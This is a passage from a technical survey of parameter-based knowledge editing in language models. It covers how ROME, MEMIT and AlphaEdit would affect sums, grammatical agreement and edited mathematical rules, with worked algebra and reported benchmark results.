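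The fraction $p$ measures how much of the vector arrives, not how much the answer changes. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (Ren, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared the change that edits cause in a layer's output with the output's usual variation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a single edit often changed the output by more than its usual variation in many directions, chiefly those where the output normally varies very little. So even a small $p$ can matter if the vector has a component in one of these directions.

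### Many edits at once

Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended the method to thousands of facts under the name MEMIT. A hard constraint for each fact would be too rigid, so MEMIT minimises the total squared error over old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as a relaxed version of ROME's objective. Let the columns of $K_1$ be the new keys, and let the columns of $R$ be the changes in output that the new facts need. The update is

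$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}\,(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$

where $C_0$ is the average of $kk^{\top}$ over ordinary text, multiplied by a weight that the researcher chooses. A typical weight is 15,000, and a larger one protects old associations at the expense of new ones.

For a single edit, the formula simplifies. An input $k$ receives the fraction

$\dfrac{k^{*\top}C_0^{-1}k}{1 + k^{*\top}C_0^{-1}k^*}$

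of the intended change. The numerator is the same as ROME's, and only the denominator has grown by 1. With $C_0 = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1)$ and the keys used above, the edited key receives 0.66 of the change and the other key about −0.03. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so the ratio between them is still −0.05. MEMIT makes a gentler edit than ROME, but within a layer a single edit is no more selective.

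MEMIT also spreads each edit across several layers, which in GPT-J are layers 3 to 8. It first finds the state that the subject's token should have at the last of these layers, and then updates the layers in order. Layer 3 supplies a sixth of the required change, layer 4 a fifth of what is still missing, and so on until layer 8 supplies the rest. After each update the method recomputes the keys, because changing one layer alters the inputs to those above it.

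AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, introduced, replaces the trade-off between old and new pairs with a projection. They collect keys for 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and find the directions in which these keys have almost no component. In practice, these are the directions whose eigenvalue in the matrix $K_0K_0^{\top}$ is at most 0.01, where $K_0$ holds the collected keys. The matrix $P$ removes everything outside these free directions, and the update becomes

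$\Delta = R K_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits. A key with no component in the free directions receives no change at all, which is the basis of the method's guarantee that it preserves existing knowledge.

After 2,000 accumulated edits to Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit scored 98.9% on reliability and MEMIT scored 65.7%. On prompts about neighbouring subjects, the model preferred the true answer 89.5% of the time before editing, 67.9% after AlphaEdit and 51.6% after MEMIT. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the collected keys, so an edit may still affect a neighbour whose key has a component in the free directions. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) adds that the projection is only approximate because it comes from a finite sample, so some of the edit leaks through.

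The two-neuron example shows how this could go wrong for sums. Suppose the projection protects the first neuron and leaves the second free. After a single first edit, a key $k$ receives a fraction $k^{*\top}Pk/(1 + k^{*\top}Pk^*)$ of the change. The key $(3, 0)$ receives nothing, as intended. But the edited key $k^* = (3, 1)$ receives 0.5 of the change and $k = (3, -1)$ receives −0.5, so the second input moves as far as the edited one, in the opposite direction. This happens because the projection removes the component that the two keys share with ordinary text and leaves only the component in which they differ.

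### Which token is the subject of a sum?

All three methods need a token at which to read the key. For the Space Needle, it is the last token of the name. *CounterMoral* (2026) tests edits to moral judgements with prompts that describe actions, so it used the last token of the phrase that names the action. It used the default layer of an editing toolkit, without causal tracing. Even for facts, the last token of the name is not always the right one. Meng and colleagues found that when GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive lookup happens at "Windows".

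In "37 + 58 =", a researcher could treat "37" as the subject, "+ 58" as the relation and "95" as the object. But the model has not yet read the rest of the sum when it processes "37", so the key is the same in "37 + 58 =", "37 + 21 =" and "37 × 2 =", and $p$ is 1 for all of them. Edits to facts have the same problem when the facts share a subject. In *Relation Also Knows* (2024), MEMIT edits to GPT-2 XL reduced a score for other facts about the same subject from 100 to 61.3, while the score for other subjects barely changed. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) edited two facts about one subject in GPT-J and found that their keys had a cosine similarity close to 1. The first edit then succeeded much less often than when the two facts had different subjects. Two edited sums that both start with 37 would conflict in the same way.

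The token "58" is the first at which the model could have access to both numbers. But in the circuits that Nikankin and colleagues traced, attention brings the two together only at the final token, so the key at "58" may contain little trace of 37. An easy solution for $v^*$ would then be one that makes the model treat 58 as 59. The edited prompt would give 96, as requested, but 27 + 58 would become 86 and 58 − 20 would become 39. This is a fourth scope, beyond the three a researcher might have intended. It is plausible because Kantamneni and Tegmark raised the score of a different answer by inserting the representation of a different number at an operand's token.

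The remaining option is to edit at the equals sign, with the whole expression as the subject. The layer matters as much as the token in this case. In GPT-J, the two numbers reach the final token mostly in layers 9 to 14, so MEMIT's usual layers for this model, 3 to 8, are too early. In those earlier layers, every sum would have nearly the same key at "=", and an edit to one would affect them all. The table gives the likely result of changing the answer to 37 + 58 to 96 at each place.

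| Place of the edit in GPT-J | What the key represents | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| "37", any layer | the first number | 37 behaves like 38 in other calculations |
| "58", early layers | mainly the second number | 58 behaves like 59 in other calculations |
| "=", layers 3 to 8 | an equals sign, and little else | many sums move towards 96 |
| "=", layers 14 to 18 | both numbers, as the model combines them | sums with similar keys move towards 96 |
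| "=", layers 19 to 27 | mainly the answer | other sums that equal 95 become 96 |

An edit in layers 14 to 18 changes the calculation while it is under way, and later layers can still respond to the change. An edit in layers 19 to 27 comes after most of the calculation and mainly affects which answer the model gives. Either edit could succeed on the edited prompt, but both differ from the method that works for facts, which edits early layers at the last token of the name.

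Some models write numbers one digit at a time. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) studied three such models, two Qwen3 models and one Gemma 3 model. These models write the 5 in 95 after the 9, so an edit that changes 95 to 96 needs the key at the token "9". Changing 99 to 100 would require a new value at the equals sign and at each digit after it. Changing one sum may therefore take several edits, each with a different key.

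### When different sums have similar keys

How far an edit to 37 + 58 spreads to other sums depends on $p$ between its key and theirs. Hu and colleagues measured $p$ for facts, using every pair of keys from 128 subjects in eleven models, from GPT-2 Small to Llama 2 13B. Most values were close to zero, especially in larger models, but the distribution had a long tail. For the Russian writers Vladimir Mayakovsky and Vladimir Bukovsky, $p$ was above 0.95 in the first layer of four models, and for "Windows 8.1" and "Mac OS X 10.1" it was 1.00 in the first layer of GPT-J.

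Hu and colleagues attribute these high values to related knowledge, but similar tokens may be a simpler explanation. The two surnames share an ending, as do the two version numbers, and in the first layer a key depends heavily on the token where the researchers read it. If so, sums are harder to separate than facts, because every sum in this format ends with an equals sign, and only the information that attention has brought to that token can distinguish one sum from another. Hu and colleagues also found more overlap in later layers, and the layers that produce the answer to a sum are in the second half of the network.

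Cosine similarity is a poor substitute for $p$. In the two-neuron example, the keys have a cosine similarity of 0.8 regardless of $C$, while $p$ is 0.8 or −0.05 depending on $C$. Hu and colleagues saw a comparable contrast in Llama 3 8B, where the raw keys did not tend to be orthogonal but most pairs were nearly so after correction by $C$.

For sums, the correction could work in the opposite direction. Wikipedia contains little arithmetic, so some neurons that are active in every sum may be rare in the sample behind $C$. Suppose the first neuron in the example is one of these, and $C = \mathrm{diag}(0.1, 1)$. Then $C^{-1}k^* = (30, 1)$ and

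$p = \dfrac{90 - 1}{90 + 1} \approx 0.98$

The editing formula ties an edit to whatever is unusual about its input, which for 37 + 58 is being a sum at all. The edit would therefore spread to other sums but leave ordinary prose alone, so it would score very well on a locality test that uses unrelated facts. AlphaEdit could have the same problem, because it leaves edits unrestricted in exactly the directions that factual text does not use.

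A researcher could respond by adding the keys of sums to the sample. That would discount what all sums have in common, but it can only help if the key for 37 + 58 also contains something of its own. Suppose a layer's key were simply one vector for the first number plus another for the second. Then

$k_{37+58} + k_{27+18} = k_{37+18} + k_{27+58}$

Because of this equation, any change to the matrix that leaves the outputs for 27 + 18, 37 + 18 and 27 + 58 alone must also leave the output for 37 + 58 alone. No edit to that matrix, whatever its rank, could therefore change only the last sum, and AlphaEdit with the other three keys protected would make no change at all. Real keys come after a non-linear function and do not obey the equation exactly. But the more nearly they do, the larger the edit vector has to be, and the more it disturbs everything else. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual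 Knowledge Editing* (2026) notes that AlphaEdit has the same limit when editing facts, because the projection weakens an edit whose key lies largely in the directions that existing keys fill.

The keys must also be similar across rewordings, so that an edit to "37 + 58 =" reaches "thirty-seven plus fifty-eight", whose last token is different. *Keys to Robust Edits* (2024) concludes from its work on facts that a model's internal representations make poor editing keys because they are both too sensitive and too unspecific, and proposes training a separate component to supply the keys. Naganna and colleagues found that the layers that produce the answer use largely the same neurons for symbols, word problems and code, so rewordings may be a smaller problem there. But in those layers, 40 + 55 is also likely to resemble 37 + 58, because both equal 95.

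A researcher could easily measure $p$ on sums by recording the keys at the equals sign for all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, then computing the fraction for each pair at each layer. This would show, before any edit, whether some layer separates 37 + 58 from its neighbours, and whether the 200 sums with the unit digits 7 and 8 form a group that one edit could affect together.

### One output direction and many answers

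A high $p$ is not enough to change a rule, because sums with different totals need different new answers. Suppose the new rule makes every answer one higher, and a ROME edit in one of the last layers raises only the score for "96", by 8 points on 37 + 58 and by $8p$ points on other sums. For 37 + 58, the model originally scored 95 at 12 and 96 at 9, so the edit raises 96 to 17 and makes it the answer. The scores for 40 + 55 are likely to be similar, so a $p$ above about 0.375 changes that answer to 96 too. For 27 + 18, the model originally scored 45 at 12 and 96 at 2, so the answer stays at 45 unless $p$ exceeds 1.25, when it becomes 96. No value of $p$ produces the required 46, because the edit doesn't raise its score.

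The edit can therefore overwrite an answer, but it cannot compute a new one for each input. It works for changing a single sum if the key is distinctive enough. If used to change the unit digit or addition as a whole, it would fail, leaving some related sums unchanged and replacing the answers to others with a single number.

An edit in an earlier layer might avoid this limit if later layers turned the same vector into different answers. Carrying may be an example, because an incoming carry raises the next digit by one whatever that digit is. *The Shape of Addition* trains one probe to read the last digit of a column's raw sum and another to read the carry as a single number. If a model represents the carry along one direction and later layers act on it, adding a fixed vector in that direction could raise many different digits by one. Both conditions need testing, because a probe shows only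 that information is present, not that the model uses it.

Mass edits are more flexible than rank-one edits. MEMIT's matrix $R$ has a separate column for every edited prompt, so a researcher can request the answer 96 for 37 + 58 and 46 for 27 + 18 in the same update. An unedited input receives a weighted mixture of all the columns, with weights that depend on its similarity to the edited keys. The update is a regularised linear regression from keys to changes in output. It will extend to new sums if the change each sum needs is a roughly linear function of its key. Otherwise the update amounts to a list of exceptions, and there is no reason to expect its changes to other sums to be correct.

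The helix account gives some reason to think that editing could raise every sum by one. Adding one rotates each circle in the helix, which changes a point's coordinates by amounts that depend linearly on those coordinates. The circles with periods 5, 10 and 100 would need two output directions each. The circle with period 2 would need one, because whole numbers occupy only two opposite points on it, and the step along the line would need one more. That makes eight directions, far more than a rank-one edit has but far fewer than a large batch can supply. If GPT-J's layers 14 to 18 do write the answer's helix, their second matrices already compute it linearly from the keys, so the keys must contain the necessary information.

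"Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer" reports a test in which MEMIT made 10,000 factual edits to GPT-J, the same number as the sums in a full addition table from 0 to 99. A researcher could use half of that table to fit an update that raises each answer by one, then test it on the other half. If the model has learned the new operation, its answers should also rise by one on the remaining sums and on sums with three-digit numbers, which lie outside the table.

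## Editing subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement

Researchers have tested edits to grammar experimentally, whereas the effect of a rank-one edit on sums is deduced from algebra. In *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied two fact-editing methods, silencing individual neurons and ROME, to agreement. They were testing the "knowledge neuron" thesis, which holds that MLP layers store facts as pairs of keys and values. They reasoned that if the same methods could also edit the choice between "this" and "these", facts and grammar might depend on a single mechanism.

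### Minimal pairs as edit targets

A minimal pair is two phrases or sentences, such as "this student" and "this students", that differ in one grammatical feature, so that only one is correct. Niu and colleagues took their pairs from BLiMP, a public collection with 1,000 pairs for each of 67 English constructions. A model gets a pair right if it assigns the correct version a higher probability.

Minimal pairs let researchers test every possible replacement, which they can't do with facts. An editor could replace Ottawa as Canada's capital with any city in the world, but a singular form in English has only the plural as its alternative. Researchers can also write as many test sentences as they want for one rule, using new nouns, irregular plurals or an adjective before the noun.

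As with a sum, a single example leaves the edit's scope open. An edit that changes "The authors are" to "The authors is" could apply to that noun alone, to every plural subject before a form of "be", or to every plural subject before any verb.

### Two number neurons in BERT

The silencing experiment used BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words. BERT uses the text on both sides of a gap, so in "Carl cures ___ horses" its choice between "those" and "that" can depend on the noun. GPT-2 and Llama 2 process text from left to right, so they cannot be tested this way.

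To find the neurons responsible, Niu and colleagues used a method that Dai and colleagues had designed for facts in 2022. It gives each MLP neuron an attribution score

$\alpha = \bar{w}\displaystyle\int_0^1 \frac{\partial P(\gamma\bar{w})}{\partial w}\,d\gamma$

where $\bar{w}$ is the neuron's normal activation and $P(w)$ is the probability of the correct word when the activation is $w$. The method raises the neuron from zero to its normal activation in small steps and adds up how strongly the probability responds. If every other neuron stays fixed, the integral equals $P(\bar{w}) - P(0)$, the probability that the correct word would lose if someone silenced this neuron. The researchers kept neurons that scored at least 20% of the maximum in a large enough share of prompts, and adjusted that share until two to five neurons remained.

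They searched for neurons for each of 283 determiner-noun combinations, using 1,000 sentences per combination. The same neuron in layer 9 of BERT (whose layers are numbered 0 to 11) appeared in the results for every combination with "these" or "those" and for none with "this" or "that". Another neuron, in layer 10, appeared for most combinations with "this" or "that" and for none with "these" or "those".

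Silencing the plural neuron lowered the probability of all the plural determiners they tested, including "two", "several" and "various", which they had not used in the search. It raised the probability of most singular ones and had little effect on neutral words such as "the". Silencing the singular neuron had a weaker effect in the opposite direction.

But silencing rarely changed the model's choices. BERT's accuracy on the basic pairs fell from 100% to 94.8%. In three variants with irregular plurals or an extra adjective, it fell by only 2.0 to 2.7 percentage points. The method is also unreliable for facts. Niu and colleagues cite reliability scores from 1.66% to 47.86%, depending on the model and dataset.

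A neuron's effect can be consistent but small. Niu and colleagues measured each change in probability relative to the smaller of the values before and after silencing. Suppose silencing a neuron lowers the probability of "those" from 0.30 to 0.15 and raises that of "that" from 0.01 to 0.02. Both count as changes of 100%, yet "those" is still more than seven times as likely as "that".

Silencing is also a weak edit, because it removes evidence for the plural without adding any for the singular. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports that a different intervention on activations inverted verb number in models from GPT-2 to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The 5.2% figure therefore probably understates how much an edit to the same two neurons could change BERT's choices.

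The two-neuron result applies only when BERT predicts the determiner. When it predicted the noun, as in "that grocery store" or "that grocery stores", the search found more than 20 neurons each for singular and plural. For subject-verb agreement, silencing neurons had less effect in Llama 2 than in GPT-2, which Niu and colleagues attribute to the fact that each neuron matters less in a larger model.

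### Grammatical number or word association?

Silencing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely. The word is also grammatical with singular nouns, as in "scattered rioting", but it occurs more often with plurals. "Any", "all" and "unified" showed similar but smaller shifts. Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to superficial cues, such as which words occur together, rather than a rule of grammar.

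The evidence for this is ambiguous. "Scattered" is more likely before a plural noun, and a model that predicts text well has to reflect that. Even a neuron that signalled only that the noun is plural would promote every word that tends to accompany plurals, whether or not grammar requires it. An invented noun with a plural ending would be a better test, since the model could not have learned which words accompany it.

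In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) found features closer to grammatical number itself. They used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break an internal state into a short list of active features. When they removed the plural features from the subject's token in Pythia-70M, the model produced singular verbs. Removing the singular features had less effect, as with the singular neuron in BERT. Two larger models gave similar results.

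The two studies explain the asymmetry differently. Niu and colleagues suspect that BERT detects plurals more easily because its tokeniser often separates plural endings from the rest of the word. Solinsky and Pakhomov infer that the model marks plurals and treats the singular as the default. If Solinsky and Pakhomov are right, an edit can make the model treat a plural subject as singular by removing the plural signal, but must add that signal to do the reverse.

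### Silencing larger groups of neurons

Later studies silenced many more components. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) studied seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, treating each entry of the residual stream as a unit. For each BLiMP construction, they used half the sentence pairs to find the 1% of units that best separated correct from incorrect sentences. In GPT-2 XL, that is 768 units. Silencing them lowered accuracy on the other half by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The average loss was 20.91 points in Gemma 3 4B but only 0.76 in DeepSeek 7B, so a procedure that works on one model may have almost no effect on another.

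They also measured how many of these units different constructions share:

| Constructions compared | Average share of units in common |
|---|---|
| Two tests of determiner-noun agreement | 69% |
| Two tests of subject-verb agreement | 40% |
| Two different types of agreement | 15–23% |
| Agreement and another kind of construction | 6–8% |

Agreement also occurs between a noun and a reflexive pronoun, as in "many teenagers were helping themselves". An edit to the units behind "these horses" could also disturb "the horses run", although the two phrases rely mostly on different units.

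*Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) reports that disrupting one class of neurons in the early layers caused a sharp rise in errors on subject-verb agreement and a smaller rise on determiner-noun agreement. The same intervention in later layers had much weaker effects. Niu and colleagues found neurons almost all in BERT's top layers, but their method favours neurons with a strong individual effect on the answer, so it may miss earlier processing that many neurons share.

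*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) identifies six neurons, in six different layers, that handle the match between "an" and a following vowel. Removing them changed the model's predictions substantially, whereas removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. Of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, keeping only these six and another four that are always active largely preserved the predictions. This match depends on neighbouring words, so it may need a simpler mechanism than agreement between a verb and a distant subject.

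### ROME and a single subject

Silencing neurons can weaken a preference, but with ROME researchers can specify a new answer. Niu and colleagues used ROME to change GPT-2 XL's next word after "The authors near the taxi drivers" from "are" to "is", with "The authors" as the subject of the edit. The edited model also wrote "is" after "The authors near the dancers", but it still used plural verbs after "The pilots near the taxi drivers" and "The pilots near the dancers".

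The ROME formula predicts this pattern. ROME computes its key at the word "authors", so the key is the same whether taxi drivers or dancers are mentioned next, and the edit applies in full to both sentences. "Pilots" produces a different key, so probably only a small fraction of the edit applies to it.

Niu and colleagues take the result as evidence that ROME changes only an association between particular tokens. But they requested a change for only one subject, so the unchanged "pilots" sentences show good locality. Those sentences would show poor generality only if the aim had been to reverse agreement for all plural subjects. The evidence is also limited to a few generated sentences, with no success rate over a larger set of nouns.

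The edit may have made the model treat "authors" as singular, in which case "The authors writes" and "The authors has" should also become more likely. Or it may only have raised the score of "is" after "authors". The edited prompt cannot distinguish these two possibilities, but a test with other verbs could.

Niu and colleagues also repeated the causal tracing that had led Meng and colleagues to edit middle layers. For facts, the traces appeared to show an early site in the middle MLP layers and a late site where attention copies the fact to the end of the prompt. For agreement in GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the two sites were no longer distinct. In subject-verb agreement, the effect of the MLP layers peaked around layers 30 to 35, and the effect of attention peaked earlier, around layer 25. Many individual facts did not show two clear sites either. These traces provide no particular reason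 to edit agreement in the middle layers, where ROME is usually applied.

### Token patterns and knowledge

Niu and colleagues conclude from these experiments that MLP layers store complex "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. Their results on agreement give this only limited support. The low rate of overturned choices shows that two neurons do not determine the answer alone, but it provides little evidence about what those neurons represent. The behaviour of "scattered" is consistent with either view, and the narrow effect of ROME matches the narrow edit requested.

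Their tests on facts are more persuasive. ROME succeeded on 96% to 100% of edited prompts in GPT-2 XL and Llama 2, but much less often when the researchers reversed the statement or used a synonym. After an edit made GPT-2 XL refer people with a toothache to a lawyer, it still referred those with "tooth pain" to a dentist. However, these results are evidence only about what ROME writes into the weights, and training may have stored the original information in a form that supports more inferences than the edit.

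The evidence for a shared mechanism is also indirect. Niu and colleagues found that, in BERT, the neurons for agreement and for facts were about equally concentrated and lay in the same layers. A method that ranks neurons by their effect on the output might find that pattern for many unrelated tasks. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) instead compared whole circuits for five tasks that test linguistic form and five that test the use of language in the world. The overlap between circuits showed no division between the two groups. But circuits for formal tasks performed better on other formal tasks than on functional ones, and the reverse was true of functional circuits. The conclusion about whether grammar and world knowledge have separate mechanisms therefore depends partly on how researchers measure separation.

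### Editing many verbs in one batch

Editing a general agreement rule requires many examples and tests on new sentences. Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, using rare verbs that models often conjugate wrongly. They trained on 240 simple examples, such as "The pilots screen incoming flight data", which the model should prefer to the version with "screens". They tested on 360 harder sentences with the same verbs, such as "The author that likes the assistants screens new documentaries frequently". To pass, a model had to assign the correct continuation at least 16 times the probability of the wrong one. The edits also had to leave the model's average error on ordinary text almost unchanged.

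When the edited model's error was allowed to rise by at most 0.01%, MEMIT raised Pythia-6.9B's success rate on agreement by 1.2 percentage points. Hewitt and colleagues then marked the subject noun explicitly, as MEMIT requires. The success rate fell by 0.2 points for agreement, but under the same limit it rose by 21.0 points for capital cities and 21.8 for company CEOs. The limit alone therefore cannot explain the failure on agreement.

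The position of the key is a likely explanation. In "The pilots screen", MEMIT reads the key at "pilots", before the verb appears, and changes the value there to favour "screen" over "screens", which ties the verb form to that noun. When the same verb has to agree with "author", the model produces a different key, so the edit has little effect. The method works for capital cities because the country's name appears in both the training and the test sentences.

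Fine-tuning did better. Hewitt and colleagues trained either all the weights or, with LoRA, only small added matrices. They also developed sense fine-tuning for the Backpack, a model that gives each word a set of "sense vectors" and predicts the next word from their weighted sum. Sense fine-tuning adjusts about ten of these vectors per example. For GPT-J, they left the weights unchanged and added the difference between the edited and unedited Backpacks' scores to GPT-J's scores as it ran. The table gives the gains in percentage points, from starting success rates of 56.4% for the Backpack and 54.5% for GPT-J.

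| Model | Permitted rise in error | All weights | LoRA | Sense fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | 0.1% | 16.7 | 15.7 | 16.4 |
| Backpack | 0.01% | 2.4 | 1.1 | 15.1 |
| Backpack | 0.001% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| GPT-J | 0.1% | 24.2 | 31.7 | 18.7 |
| GPT-J | 0.01% | 6.1 | 6.2 | 18.1 |
| GPT-J | 0.001% | −0.1 | 2.0 | 11.9 |

Ordinary fine-tuning improved agreement in new and more complex sentences, but most of the gain disappeared under tighter limits. Sense fine-tuning kept much more of the gain, but it raised the Backpack's error score on ordinary sentences that contained the edited nouns and verbs. That score started at 58.1 and rose by 5.4 points under the loosest limit, 1.9 under the middle one and only 0.1 under the strictest. LoRA and full fine-tuning left it almost unchanged.

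A sense vector promotes the same words wherever the model uses it, and Hewitt and colleagues say that its most obvious use is to change associations between words. Part of the gain could therefore come from links between particular nouns and verb forms. All these edits aimed to make the models apply an existing English rule more consistently, so they don't show whether the same methods could teach a model to write "is" after every plural subject.

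## Editing mathematical rules and their numerical instances

Researchers who edit mathematical formulas replace a true rule with a false one, then test whether the model can state the new rule and calculate with it. These abilities differ because a model can recall the formula for the geometric mean much as it recalls a capital city, but it has to calculate to find the geometric mean of 16 and 9.

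A formula is a clearer target for editing than a single sum because its variables cover every pair of numbers. An edit that changes the answer to 37 + 58 from 95 to 96 does not specify which other sums should change.

### Correcting one equation at a time

Early work on arithmetic edits dealt with single equations. *DUNE* (Akyürek, Pan and colleagues, 2023) defined an edit as any sentence that should change a model's outputs, rather than as a subject, relation and object. The arithmetic part of the benchmark has 184 true equations, such as 54 × 76 = 4104, and 1,065 word problems that need them. In one problem, a shop owner buys 76 dozen T-shirts at $54 a dozen. GPT-4 wrote the problems, then solved each one separately so that its answer could be checked against the equation.

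Akyürek and colleagues fine-tuned some models on the text of the edits. In other tests, they stored the edits and added the best match to the prompt. One matching method was BM25, a standard search formula that compares words. Another was SERAC, Mitchell and colleagues' memory-based editor, which uses a trained classifier to predict whether an edit applies to a question. To set an upper limit, they put the correct equation in the prompt themselves. They did not test ROME or MEMIT. The table gives the percentage of word problems that each model answered correctly.

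| Model | No edit | Fine-tuning | BM25 | SERAC | Right equation in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XXL | 8.6 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 43.9 | 95.5 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 43.0 | 43.0 | 42.9 | 59.9 | 82.3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 87.8 | – | 87.7 | 87.7 | 90.3 |
| GPT-4 | 90.0 | – | 90.0 | 90.0 | 96.2 |
| Bard | 82.9 | – | 83.1 | 88.1 | 99.4 |

Fine-tuning on the equations barely helped. It trains a model to reproduce "54 * 76 = 4104", a string that never appears in the T-shirt problem. Even with the right equation in the prompt, when it only had to match the equation to the story and copy the result, Llama 2 failed on almost 18% of the problems. A wrong equation could lower accuracy. When the researchers chose the edit by comparing embeddings, vectors that summarise the meaning of a text, Llama 2's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 32.7% and GPT-3.5's from 87.8% to 78.5%.

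Every word problem uses the same numbers as its equation, so a model could pass by memorising 184 results and still multiply as badly as before. *MULFE* (2024), a later benchmark for free-text edits, did include adapted versions of methods that locate and rewrite particular weights, the family that includes ROME and MEMIT. It found that edited models behaved inconsistently across levels of generalisation and that the higher levels remained difficult.

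### One rule in three forms

To edit a procedure, researchers need to change the rule and test it on new numbers. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models*, did this with 200 rules from mathematics and physics. They built on RuleEdit, a benchmark of 80 geometry rules that Jizhi Zhang, Dylan Hou and colleagues released in 2026, and named the larger set RuleEdit-200. Each rule comes in three forms. For the geometric mean, which is really √(ab), they are:

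| Form | What the prompt asks for | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | the formula for two numbers a and b | G = √(a + b) |
| Description | the rule in words | taking the square root of the sum of the numbers |
| Instance | the geometric mean of 16 and 9 | G = √(16 + 9) = 5 |

The true geometric mean of 16 and 9 is 12, so a model that answers 5 is not relying on the old rule.

The researchers took their rules from Wikipedia's mathematics pages and an introductory physics textbook. They kept only rules that fit on one line and didn't have many conditions, so most should need only substitution and a few steps of arithmetic. Gemini, Google's language model, wrote the prompts and answers from a template, and one annotator checked that the three forms agreed.

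Even an explicit formula leaves some consequences undefined. Under the true rule, the mean of three numbers is the cube root of their product, but the edited rule does not specify whether it becomes the square root of their sum, the cube root of their sum, or something else. The benchmark avoids this problem by testing close variants of the edited case.

Wang and colleagues had the edited models write free-form answers and used another language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, to grade them. They reported reliability, generality and locality, along with two measures designed for rules. Instance portability measures how often the model applies the new rule correctly to given numbers. Rule understanding measures how consistently the new rule appears across the formula, description and instance.

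### A stated rule that the model does not apply

The table gives the percentage scores of four existing methods on Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. GRACE stores each correction outside the weights and applies it only when the model's internal state is close to a stored one. The last method puts the new rule in the prompt. The researchers did not compare locality for these two methods because neither changes the weights.

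| Method | Reliability | Generality | Locality | Instance portability | Rule understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 93.2 | 39.8 | 48.1 | 33.9 | 15.4 |
| MEMIT | 97.2 | 51.7 | 48.3 | 36.5 | 20.3 |
| GRACE | 92.3 | 1.3 | – | 5.3 | 2.1 |
| Rule in the prompt | 92.6 | 66.7 | – | 52.8 | 27.2 |

After a MEMIT edit, the model gave the requested answer 97% of the time but applied the rule to numbers only 37% of the time. Each of these methods edited one form at a time, and the scores are averages over the three forms. The low rule-understanding scores therefore measure how poorly an edit to one form carries over to the others.

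The ROME formula suggests that the transfer fails because of how the later layers use the edit. The formula prompt and the description prompt both begin "The geometric mean", so the key at "mean" is the same and the edited layer outputs the new value in full for both. ROME finds that value by searching for a vector that makes the model write one particular answer, such as "√(a + b)". The search does not require the same vector to produce "the square root of the sum" when the prompt asks for a description.

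Putting the rule in the prompt scored higher than ROME and MEMIT on generality, instance portability and rule understanding in all four models tested: Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2-7B, GPT-J and Llama 3 8B. But even with the new rule in its prompt, Qwen2.5-7B applied it correctly in only 53% of the numerical tests. Part of the difficulty is therefore getting a model to apply an unfamiliar rule, whether the rule is in the weights or the prompt.

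The same gap appears outside mathematics. A separate benchmark, also called *RuleEdit* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2025), covers legal, medical and historical rules. One rule sets the penalty for drivers whose breath alcohol is between 0.20% and 0.80%, and a matching instance is a question about a driver at 0.56%. After 100 edits to Llama 2 7B, GRACE scored 94.0% on reliability but 2.2% on portability, while ROME scored below 15% on a measure of overlap with the correct answer. *RelEdit* (Niu, Peng and colleagues) reports that after a concept's definition was edited, models struggled to reason about related concepts and examples.

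### Different layers for formulas and instances

Wang and colleagues suspected that the transfer fails because a model handles the three forms in different layers. They tested this with causal tracing on the unedited rules, adding noise to the subject, which was the rule's name, such as "geometric mean".

In all four models, the largest effects occurred at the subject's last token, but at different depths:

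| Model | Formulas and descriptions | Instances |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | layers 2–4 | layers 13–15 |
| Qwen2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B | layers 3–5 | layers 12–14 |
| Llama 3 8B | layers 7–9 | layers 15–16 |

Wang and colleagues link the early layers to symbols and concepts, and the middle layers to computation. The pattern is consistent across models, but the 1,000 prompts for each form are only 200 prompts, each repeated five times.

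The link with computation is less secure. In the instance prompt "The geometric mean of 3, 9, and 27 is", the numbers follow the subject, so the state at "mean" cannot contain a partial result. The noise also leaves the numbers intact. Restoring the state recovers the information that the task concerns a geometric mean. For prompts like this one, the peak in the middle layers shows where the model still depends on information about which rule to use. The calculation must happen at a later token, as it does in the circuit studies of addition.

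### Editing two groups of layers

Their method, Distributed Multi-Layer Editing (DMLE), adapts MEMIT to this pattern. It makes one update for the formula and description together and applies it to the early layers. It makes another for the instance and applies it to the middle layers. The joint update is the matrix that best fits both sets of key-value pairs:

$\Delta W_{fd} = \arg\min_{\hat W}\left(\sum \lVert \hat W k_f - v_f\rVert^2 + \sum \lVert \hat W k_d - v_d\rVert^2\right)$

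where $f$ marks the pairs for formulas and $d$ those for descriptions. The instance update minimises the same kind of error over the instance pairs alone.

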